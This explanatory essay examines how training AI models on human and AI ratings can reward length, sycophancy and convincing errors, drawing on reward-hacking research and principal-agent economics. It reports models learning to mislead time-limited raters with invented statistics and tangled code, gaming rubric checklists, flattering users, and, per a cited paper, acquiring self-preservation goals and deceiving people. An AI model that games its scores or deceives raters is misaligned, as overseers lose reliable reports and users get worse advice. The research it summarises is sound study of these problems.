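Suppose the baker describes her dispute to an AI chatbot before she sees a lawyer. It might advise her in three sentences to offer the supplier a settlement, or it might put the same advice in the ninth paragraph of a two-page answer about contract law, expert witnesses and court fees. Nobody pays a chatbot by the page, but its developer has probably trained it on ratings of other answers, so the reply she gets depends partly on which answers the raters, who may be people or AI models, scored highly.

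### How ratings train a model

Training on ratings starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate sample answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe what happens next in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method. The developer collects comparisons, each consisting of a question, two answers and the rater's choice between them. It uses these to train a reward model, which predicts raters' judgements by giving every answer a score. If two answers score R1 and R2, the predicted probability that a rater would choose the first is

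e^R1/(e^R1 + e^R2)

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and an answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 about 73% of the time.

The language model then answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People don't read most of these answers, because that would cost too much. What the program tries to raise is

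R − λD

where D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and λ sets the penalty for moving. Without a penalty, the model could end up producing strange text that happens to score well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises that score, but the baker needs the answer to be correct and to leave her better off once she has acted on it.

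Raters usually see the answer but not what follows from it. Someone comparing the two replies to the baker will never learn whether the supplier settled. A rating therefore doesn't measure outcomes, although developers often treat it as if it did. It doesn't quite measure activity either, since a rater can mark an answer down for padding.

A rating can still reward activity if raters or reward models treat the amount of material in an answer as a sign of its quality. Long answers and answers written to cover a checklist raise this problem. Unlike a timesheet, a rating can also reward pleasing the rater. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is one example, and errors that sound convincing are another. Guessing is a separate problem that arises because many tests deduct nothing for a wrong answer.

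### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues trained small language models on three sets of comparisons, and the training made the answers longer in all three cases. For general questions, people had chosen between the answers. For technical questions, the preferred answer had more upvotes on a website. For conversations, an AI model had written both replies, one of them deliberately worse.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
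|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the untrained answers, usual reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the untrained answers, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The third row compares answers of similar length from before and after training. For general questions, almost all of the rise in score came from longer answers.

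For the last row, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. These models won about as often as those trained on raters' choices. AI raters picked the winners, and they may favour longer answers. But on general questions the models trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as those trained in the usual way. Choosing the longest of eight answers from a model without this training gave 141 tokens on average and won only 48% of the time. So the training for length must have improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from merely repeating itself, so it added description instead.

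An extra paragraph can help. If the long reply tells the baker that she has only a few weeks left to sue, a rater should prefer it. An attorney paid by the page may also have written some necessary words, but he earned the same for unnecessary ones, and these reward models made very little distinction between the two.

The bias towards length seems to come mainly from the reward model. Raters only slightly preferred longer answers, yet for general questions the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the comparisons so that length gave no advantage, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, apparently because it had learned little apart from length. A different change to its training cut the correlation to 0.35 while keeping accuracy at 62.5%.

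Corrections later in the process had less effect. None of the corrections worked in all three settings, and even when they worked, answers still ended up longer than before training. A direct penalty for length made training fail in two of the settings.

Developers can also correct for length when comparing finished models. If one model beats another in 60% of all comparisons but in only 50% of those where the two answers are equally long, its length-controlled score would be 50%. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses AI raters, has published such scores since 2024, using a statistical model to estimate which model would have won at equal length. This removes an easy way to climb a ranking, but it also removes credit for answers that were longer for good reason.

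Long answers were still a problem in 2026. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that evaluations of leading models now penalise them on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. It also describes an experiment in which training made a small model's medical answers four times as long and much less appropriate. Cutting the answers by 42% did not make them any more appropriate. The extra length resulted from what the training rewarded, and a word limit would not have corrected that.

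### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also get a high rating by flattering the reader. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced by newer models. They asked factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, tentatively suggesting a wrong answer reduced an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

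To see whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They estimated how much 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, affected the choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so they tended to favour truthful answers that agreed with the user, but an answer can't be both when the user is wrong.

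The researchers then took 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They could not look anything up, and they found the wrong answers convincing.

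Training on ratings had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms grew during this stage of Claude 2's training, but the model was already sycophantic when the stage began. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, two forms of sycophancy declined. The chosen answers were even less sycophantic when the researchers simply put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it.

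In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families to find the stage at which sycophancy appears. Some versions came from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and some from after it. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before that training and present in every version after it. When the user named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later training is therefore the likely source of the habit, but it includes imitation of sample answers as well as ratings, so ratings may be only partly responsible. Yao and colleagues also found a second form of sycophancy with a different origin.

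In the best-known case outside a laboratory, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

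This is the company's own diagnosis, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Still, the explanation is credible because it embarrasses the company, and it fits what Sharma and colleagues had found in older data. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging the conversation she has just had. If the chatbot tells the baker that she is completely right and should fight to the end, she may press it months before she sees how the fight has hurt her. The Indian insurance agents who went along with their customers' mistaken beliefs had a similar advantage over agents who corrected them.

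Researchers know less about how much this harms users than about how often it happens. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they do not evaluate how people perceive it. They also found sycophancy hard to separate from related behaviour. An assistant that gives way to an objection, for instance, may be flattering the user or sensibly allowing for the chance that she knows better. Sharma and colleagues concede that it is hard to say how far a model should defer. Counting changed answers can't settle that question unless someone has checked which answer was right.

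### Errors that sound right

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on ratings makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing, using two tasks where they could establish the right answer.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained one version of the model on judgements from this kind of task and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

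The other task was programming. Students who had experience with the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own examples. In a pilot study, students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, although a program had to pass about 34 to count as correct.

| | Questions, task-specific ratings | Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programming |
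|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters with a 58.5% error rate were choosing between two answers, so they did worse after reading the model's argument than they would have by guessing.

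The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more persuasive afterward. In one answer, a string of invented economic statistics completely convinced a rater. The trained model also argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier one sometimes defended one option and then chose the other. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer separate parts. The students found it hard to follow and relied on their own tests instead, which the faulty programs often passed.

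The raters used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the result. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the raters making more errors after the model's training. When the researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, its correctness improved and its errors misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the faulty reward caused the problem. Nobody had asked for misleading answers, and the finding holds whether or not the model intended to mislead anyone.

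These models were small and are now several generations old, and three minutes is little time for such a long passage. Raters with an hour might have caught most of the errors. But a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of ratings can seldom pay for an hour each, and Wen and colleagues note that people on public rating sites often spend about a minute. Spot checks by the developer's own staff are not a complete safeguard, since the staff could be misled in the same way.

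One possible correction is to give raters help, such as an AI model that criticises the answer or writes tests for the program. Wen and colleagues say that few studies had tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect these errors from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

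### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

Developers also judge models by tests with known answers, which don't depend on a rater's taste. These tests measure outcomes, but most leave out part of the outcome. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with invented details.

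Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both answer the same 60 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one-in-four chance of being right. On those 40, one model answers "I don't know" and the other guesses. If a correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70 on average. The second model also gives an average of 30 wrong answers, which don't lower its score.

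Kalai and colleagues propose a deduction for wrong answers, with the terms written into the question. The instructions would say to answer only if more than t confident, where t is a number such as 0.75, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering and zero from "I don't know". The expression is positive only when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to follow the instruction. For the two models in the example, the results would be as follows.

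| Required confidence | Points lost for a wrong answer | Honest model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |

Some school exams have used deductions of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to use them too, instead of leaving them to separate tests for invented facts, because a developer whose model does well on one honesty test but badly on nine other tests will still look bad.

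Scoring does not cause all invented facts. A model first learns from a large body of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, and the argument about scoring explains why it may not. That argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment that tested whether changing the scoring stops the guessing.

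Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, so they know how developers use benchmarks, but blaming the tests is also convenient for a company whose models make false claims. The argument holds regardless of who makes it. A firm that counted its lawyers' wins and ignored their losses would encourage them to take hopeless cases to court, as long as losing did them no harm. A chatbot's confident guess about the baker's deadline for suing could be worse for her than no answer, because she might stop looking for the correct date.

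### Checklists for professional answers

Most questions that clients ask a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser have no single right answer that a computer could check. Developers increasingly score AI answers to such a question with a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for that question. An AI rater decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the available points it earns. In principle this is better than asking which of two answers seems nicer, because anyone can see what earned the points.

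Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models this way on medical and scientific questions. They checked the scores with a panel of three much stronger AI models.

Some of the gains came from mistakes by the AI rater. With a weaker rater, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned medical points early in training and 65% by the end. This rater would give credit when an answer included only one of two required items, implied something without stating it, or mentioned a related idea instead of the required one. A stronger rater made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, and the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of new medical points, with no upward trend.

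The checklist remained a problem even with the stronger rater. The panel compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions using that rater. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The panel found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

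Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation after sorting almost 13,000 criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the points, while those for whether a claim is true or the answer avoids something undesirable carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easy, but listing every way it could go wrong is much harder. During training, the model met many more of the criteria about content but did slightly worse on those about truth and restraint. The researchers did not change the balance of points and train again, so they haven't shown that the balance caused the decline.

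*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a causal test because it changes how the points add up while keeping the criteria the same. Training a small model under the usual scoring rule raised its score on the medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

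The reason is visible in the scoring, before any training. The researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as merely rewording an answer changed it. In the terms of the two-task model, the checklist rewarded mentioning things, with little reward for deciding what mattered.

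Suppose a checklist for the feverish baby has 12 equally weighted criteria, and one of them is to say when to go to hospital. An answer that meets the other 11 scores 92%. If the criteria are split into three groups of four, and a group counts only when all four are met, the same answer scores 67%. Grouping criteria this way, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Adding a condition that voids a group, such as when an answer delays urgent care, raised appropriateness to 36.8 and the checklist score to 35.0.

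That is better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model did have an advantage, because its cautious answers left out much of what was on the checklists. Another comparison in the paper counts more against checklists, because models trained only to imitate good answers from the same collection ended up more appropriate than the untrained model.

Other proposed corrections make a checklist harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so a standard phrase that satisfies one of them isn't always rewarded. Random removal still can't reward a quality that no criterion describes.

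The damage also varies with the kind of work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI raters working without a checklist both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, disagreed about science, and overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's creative and other writing. A story may improve when it contains more of what a reader asked for, whereas a parent with a sick baby needs one decision before anything else.

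AI raters did almost all the scoring in these experiments, so the experiments don't show that any patient was harmed. They also don't cover law or finance, although rubrics for both exist, but the medical results suggest what to look for there. A checklist for the baker's question might award points for mentioning the contract, the evidence, the deadline, the court fees and the possibility of settling. A model could earn nearly all of those points without telling her to settle.

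### Rating an answer after its consequences

If the trouble is that raters judge too early, they could wait and see what happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster method, in which raters saw simulated consequences of an answer before they rated it.

Their main example was a shopping assistant. A customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution can't see the full specifications, so she asks the assistant and then decides what to buy. Ordinarily, she rates the conversation at once. An assistant that falsely assures her that a set has 8K resolution may get a good rating, because she leaves pleased. In the alternative, another AI model simulates what she buys and whether it meets her requirement, and the rating comes afterwards.

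The simulation uses facts about the product, not the assistant's claims, so a false promise can still persuade the customer to buy the wrong television but can't make it perform better in the simulation. Even an imperfect simulation gives the assistant less reason to create false hopes, if the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained AI assistants with an AI model as the customer, then tested two of the assistants on 200 people. They scored each outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement, and up to 1 if it was suitable, with a lower score if the customer paid more than necessary.

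| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have chosen the worse assistant because of a negligible difference. On this scale, that assistant's customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their immediate satisfaction had no significant relationship with the value of their purchase. With the other assistant, the relationship was significant, and customers tended to be more satisfied when their purchase was worth more.

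The people in this study made pretend purchases in ten scenarios, with small models and replies written in advance. Each scenario had a clear requirement, which the product either met or didn't. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

Professional advice is also hard to rate because clients may never learn what they missed. A television buyer eventually learns whether she chose well, but the baker could follow a chatbot's advice to go to court, win, and give it five stars without ever hearing about the settlement she could have had. To correct her rating, the simulation would also have to predict what the supplier would have offered and show her that prediction.

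## How far does the comparison between professionals and AI systems hold?

A law firm that pays its lawyers for hours worked and a developer that trains a chatbot on ratings have a similar problem, because neither can see how much the client or user benefits. But a chatbot, unlike a lawyer, has no career or living expenses, so some of what economists and lawyers know about professionals may not apply to AI systems.

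### Contracts with gaps

A reward function is a rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the employee earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people don't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Designers of reward functions face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

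Since such gaps are largely unavoidable, a designer should look for the incomplete reward that does the least damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about teachers and builders is relevant here. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is harder to reward the car for letting other drivers merge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may have to reward quick arrival less for an unreliable reward for cooperation to have much effect.

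Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe how courts and customs in effect add terms to human contracts, which doesn't happen with reward functions. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, while a worker paid by the box will walk around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. They conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult such norms. A fixed list wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

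Language models have narrowed this gap since 2018 because they learn from text full of human norms. A current chatbot would probably tell a removal worker to watch out for the vase. But a model can learn a norm from text and then learn from ratings to ignore it, much as the assistants abandoned correct answers when users objected.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a similar comparison with the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent (a system that can take actions as well as write text) to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to treat customers. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, disclose important facts and act loyally. Kolt thinks AI agents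 raise the same problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty.

Kolt has less confidence in the usual remedies of pay, penalties and monitoring, which evolved for human agents and may not work on systems that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. He also sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But they can still serve a user badly, for example by using her confidential information to produce personalised marketing.

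### What happens to whatever the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, continually raising a score that omits some of what people value eventually makes them worse off, without limit. The proof applies to any process that keeps raising such a score, so it doesn't depend on an AI system's goals.

The model describes the world by L attributes that a person values, such as how complete a chatbot's answers are and how clear its advice is. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum. The score depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and increases with each of those. The process moves through possible states and eventually raises the score to its maximum.

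If the process settles in some state, every attribute that the score omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the process could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes, and get a better score, so it would not have settled.

An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. The first is that any large enough change to the world makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

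For any utility level u, however low, the first condition guarantees that one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest score among them. If an omitted attribute has room to fall in that state, the process can lower it and raise one that counts, which gives a higher score than any state with utility of at least u. A process that reaches the highest possible score must therefore end with utility below u. The lower u is, the further the omitted attribute must be able to fall.

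For example, let x be how complete a chatbot's answers are and y how clear their advice is. The reader's utility is x + y, but her attention is limited, so x and y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 8. The score depends only on x.

| Completeness, x | Highest possible clarity, y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.23 | 3.73 |
| 2.9 | −0.90 | 2.00 |
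| 2.99 | −4.18 | −1.19 |

At first the score and the reader's utility rise together, which would encourage a developer who checked early. Past x = 2, the reader loses more from the drop in clarity than they gain from added completeness. As completeness approaches 3, which it can never reach, clarity falls without limit. This outcome depends on the condition about minimums. If clarity could not fall below 1, the process would end with a utility of about 3.58, which is still higher than where it began.

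In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the score includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, continued optimisation eventually does more harm than good.

Real training stops well before the score reaches its maximum, and the penalty also limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to predict when the decline will begin, or whether training will get that far. The medical checklists raised models' scores while making their answers less appropriate, which suggests that training sometimes does get that far.

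Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the process leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but somebody has to protect a long list of things nobody has written down. The second is for people to revise the score as they go. In the example, they should reward completeness until it reaches 2 and then stop. This works if the process doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste them, it might give up a lot of clarity for a trivial gain in completeness, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once.

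### Are cleverer agents worse agents?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AI will make measurable goals, such as profits or fewer reported crimes, much easier to pursue than the things people really want. He fears that people will gradually lose control of where society is heading. The economist Robin Hanson replied that research on principals and agents does not support the prediction of such a disaster.

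Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, lists many factors that economists have found to make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence is not among them. Most models of delegation already assume that agents reason perfectly and still predict only modest losses. Hanson suspects a 12-year-old monarch would be better off choosing cleverer advisers. He thinks people who believe AI is radically different should have to show why.

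For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the principal-agent literature and consulted several economists. They found little evidence in it either way. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude the kind of accident many AI researchers fear, in which a system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. Despite extensive searching, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. The models also usually assume that courts will enforce contracts, and small changes to the models' assumptions can reverse their conclusions.

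Economists generally measure losses by "agency rents", the extra that agents gain because principals can't see everything they know and do. Carlier and Davidson point out that this measure leaves out some important harms. For example, if an agent spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal, her rent has not increased.

In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's article, Hanson objected that critics could say the same of any theory, since every theory makes assumptions. He added that people in ordinary agency relationships are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists could model that unawareness too. Carlier and Davidson answered that such models teach little, because their conclusions follow almost directly from what they assume about the principal's ignorance.

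Hanson is right that cleverness alone does not necessarily harm the principal. The monarch can notice that an adviser serves him badly and dismiss him, whereas the people in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem set a score and never change it. With a fixed score, a more capable system may do more harm because it gets further past the point where gains become losses. A clever adviser paid for every decree could also do more damage than a dull one. So the outcome depends heavily on whether developers notice a bad score and correct it in time, and neither side's models can predict whether they will.

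### Reward without a wage

A lawyer whose firm pays bonuses for billed hours knows about the bonuses and wants them. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we should not assume the same of a model. In training, reward is a signal used to adjust the model, strengthening whatever led to the rewarded output. The model gets nothing it can keep or spend. It might come to pursue high ratings, or it might just acquire habits that happened to earn them, such as writing long answers.

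A model that had acquired the goal of high ratings might look for new ways to get them, including deceiving raters. A model with a habit of writing long answers would keep doing so even for a user who hated them. Both would behave similarly during training, so a developer can't tell from a rising score which kind she has.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this question by using "incentivized" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. The paper borrows a theory from the economics of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answers. Training penalises the solver for errors that the auditor catches. It rewards the auditor for catching errors but lowers that reward for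 each check.

In a simple version of their model, the solver's incentive favours good answers if

p × (rA − rM) > Ω

where p is the chance of a check, rA and rM are the solver's rewards for good and bad answers, and Ω is what it gains from a persuasive wrong answer. If rA − rM is 2 and Ω is 0.5, the auditor has to check more than 25% of answers. With a penalty large enough to make the difference 4, more than 12.5% would do.

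However, a heavier penalty for the solver may not improve the answers for long. If the solver rarely makes mistakes, the auditor seldom gains by checking and learns to check less, which gives the solver an incentive to make mistakes again. Where the two incentives balance, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, so a heavier penalty for the solver only reduces checking.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards of both models throughout training. With small coding models, this reduced invented or unfounded answers by as much as 52% compared with their best alternative. The result would need repeating with larger models, but it suggests that the economics of incentives can help developers even if a model has no desires.

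### Is missing information the whole problem?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts human agents, who have desires of their own, with AI, where misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". The paper argues that if we could describe the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine.

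"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a person knows what she values and a robot doesn't, but both are rewarded according to her values. This gives the robot a reason to learn her preferences and gives her a reason to teach it. In one example, they make two kinds of office supplies. The person makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

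Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she worked alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected her to work this way, and considered every preference equally likely beforehand, would infer from the two paperclips that a paperclip was worth 0.75 to her on average. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she made one of each instead, and the robot understood this to mean that she hardly cared which, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would give up 0.04 on her own work to gain 3.2 on the robot's.

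Missing information explains some failures, such as the convincing errors that Wen and colleagues' model learned to make when raters had too little time to catch them. But even if developers describe the right reward function, the model they train may not follow it. They reward a finite sample of outputs, and the model may learn a habit that fits those outputs and fails elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later listed unsolved learning problems among the reasons for faulty rewards. The 2016 claim would cover almost any mistake if "missing information" included what developers don't know about what the model has learned.

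People can also disagree about what an AI system should do, even when everyone's wishes are known. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, agrees that an AI system has no values of its own at the start, and treats the choice of principals as a separate source of misalignment, alongside faulty objectives and missing information. The baker wants to settle cheaply, her supplier wants to keep his money, and the chatbot's developer wants customers to return. Even a chatbot that knew exactly what each of them wanted couldn't satisfy all three.

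In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) also point out that a developer trains one model with the help of a small group of raters, and then millions of people with different values use it. To study the conflicts this can create, they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both to act in a customer's best interests and to represent a company. In one case, the customer wanted an electric car but the instructions described a deep commitment to Shell's profits, and the models sometimes chose a petrol car for her.

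This is weak evidence of a hidden interest, because the instructions told the models to care about Shell. In another test, the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film and the models consistently chose a romantic comedy, a choice many people would think right. Both models are now old. The experiment does show that an AI system can identify what the customer wants and choose something else, because its instructions or training give weight to somebody other than the customer.

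The contrast with human agents would weaken further if AI systems developed goals that nobody had given them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that agents based on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people. The claim that AI misalignment comes "entirely" from missing information was reasonable for a machine that starts with an explicit reward function and follows it, but it is too strong for models that acquire their behaviour through training.

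### Where the two differ

Training on ratings changes the model itself, whereas pay influences a person who already exists. The baker's lawyer had opinions, habits and friends before the firm offered him a bonus, and he can ignore the bonus, resent it or resign. A profession's behaviour shifts over years towards what its score rewards, as members learn what pays, copy each other, and leave or stay. A single round of training can change a model's behaviour without any of this, and a developer need not pay the model enough to stay or compensate it for risk. A model also starts with no interests that would make it resist a better score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think conflict can begin once training has given a system an objective that differs from what people want.

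Fatigue partly protects clients from professionals who are scored on activity. In the two-task model, the lawyer stops drafting when another page is too tiring to be worth the bonus. A chatbot doesn't tire, so the length of its answers depends on its training, its instructions and the cost of computing. An AI agent can try 500 ways to pass a test when a person would have given up after five.

Professionals also have licences and careers to lose. A lawyer who invents hours may never practise again, and that prospect can deter him even when his pay encourages overbilling. The threat of losing a licence would not deter a chatbot, but a chatbot also has no prospect of partnership to motivate it to prolong a dispute. Its developer has a reputation to protect and can be sued, so penalties are more likely to work on the developer, provided that somebody can show the harm.

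An AI system's errors also spread differently from a professional's. A lawyer with 200 clients who gives bad advice to one in 100 harms two of them. A chatbot with the same error rate and 10 million users harms 100,000. A second opinion also helps less, because a friend who asks the same chatbot will probably get the same bad advice, whereas another lawyer might spot the first one's mistake. But corrections can reach every user quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

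The difference that most favours AI is that researchers can run a model again. The audit of financial advisers needed people to pose as clients, but researchers can ask a chatbot the same question 1,000 times and change only the answer the user hopes to hear. They can compare the model before and after training, which nobody can do with a lawyer who has spent ten years at a firm. They can also look at the model's internal activity, though this doesn't reliably reveal misleading errors.

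These tests help researchers more than users. The baker has one dispute and will not ask about it 1,000 times. Repeating a question shows only what the chatbot answers, so somebody still has to decide which answer would have served her best. An AI answer can therefore remain a credence good for the person who relies on it, even if the chatbot's developer can study it closely.

### When gaming spreads to other conduct

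Campbell worried that a score would corrupt the activity it measured. Recent experiments have tested whether learning to game a score can also change how a model behaves in other situations.

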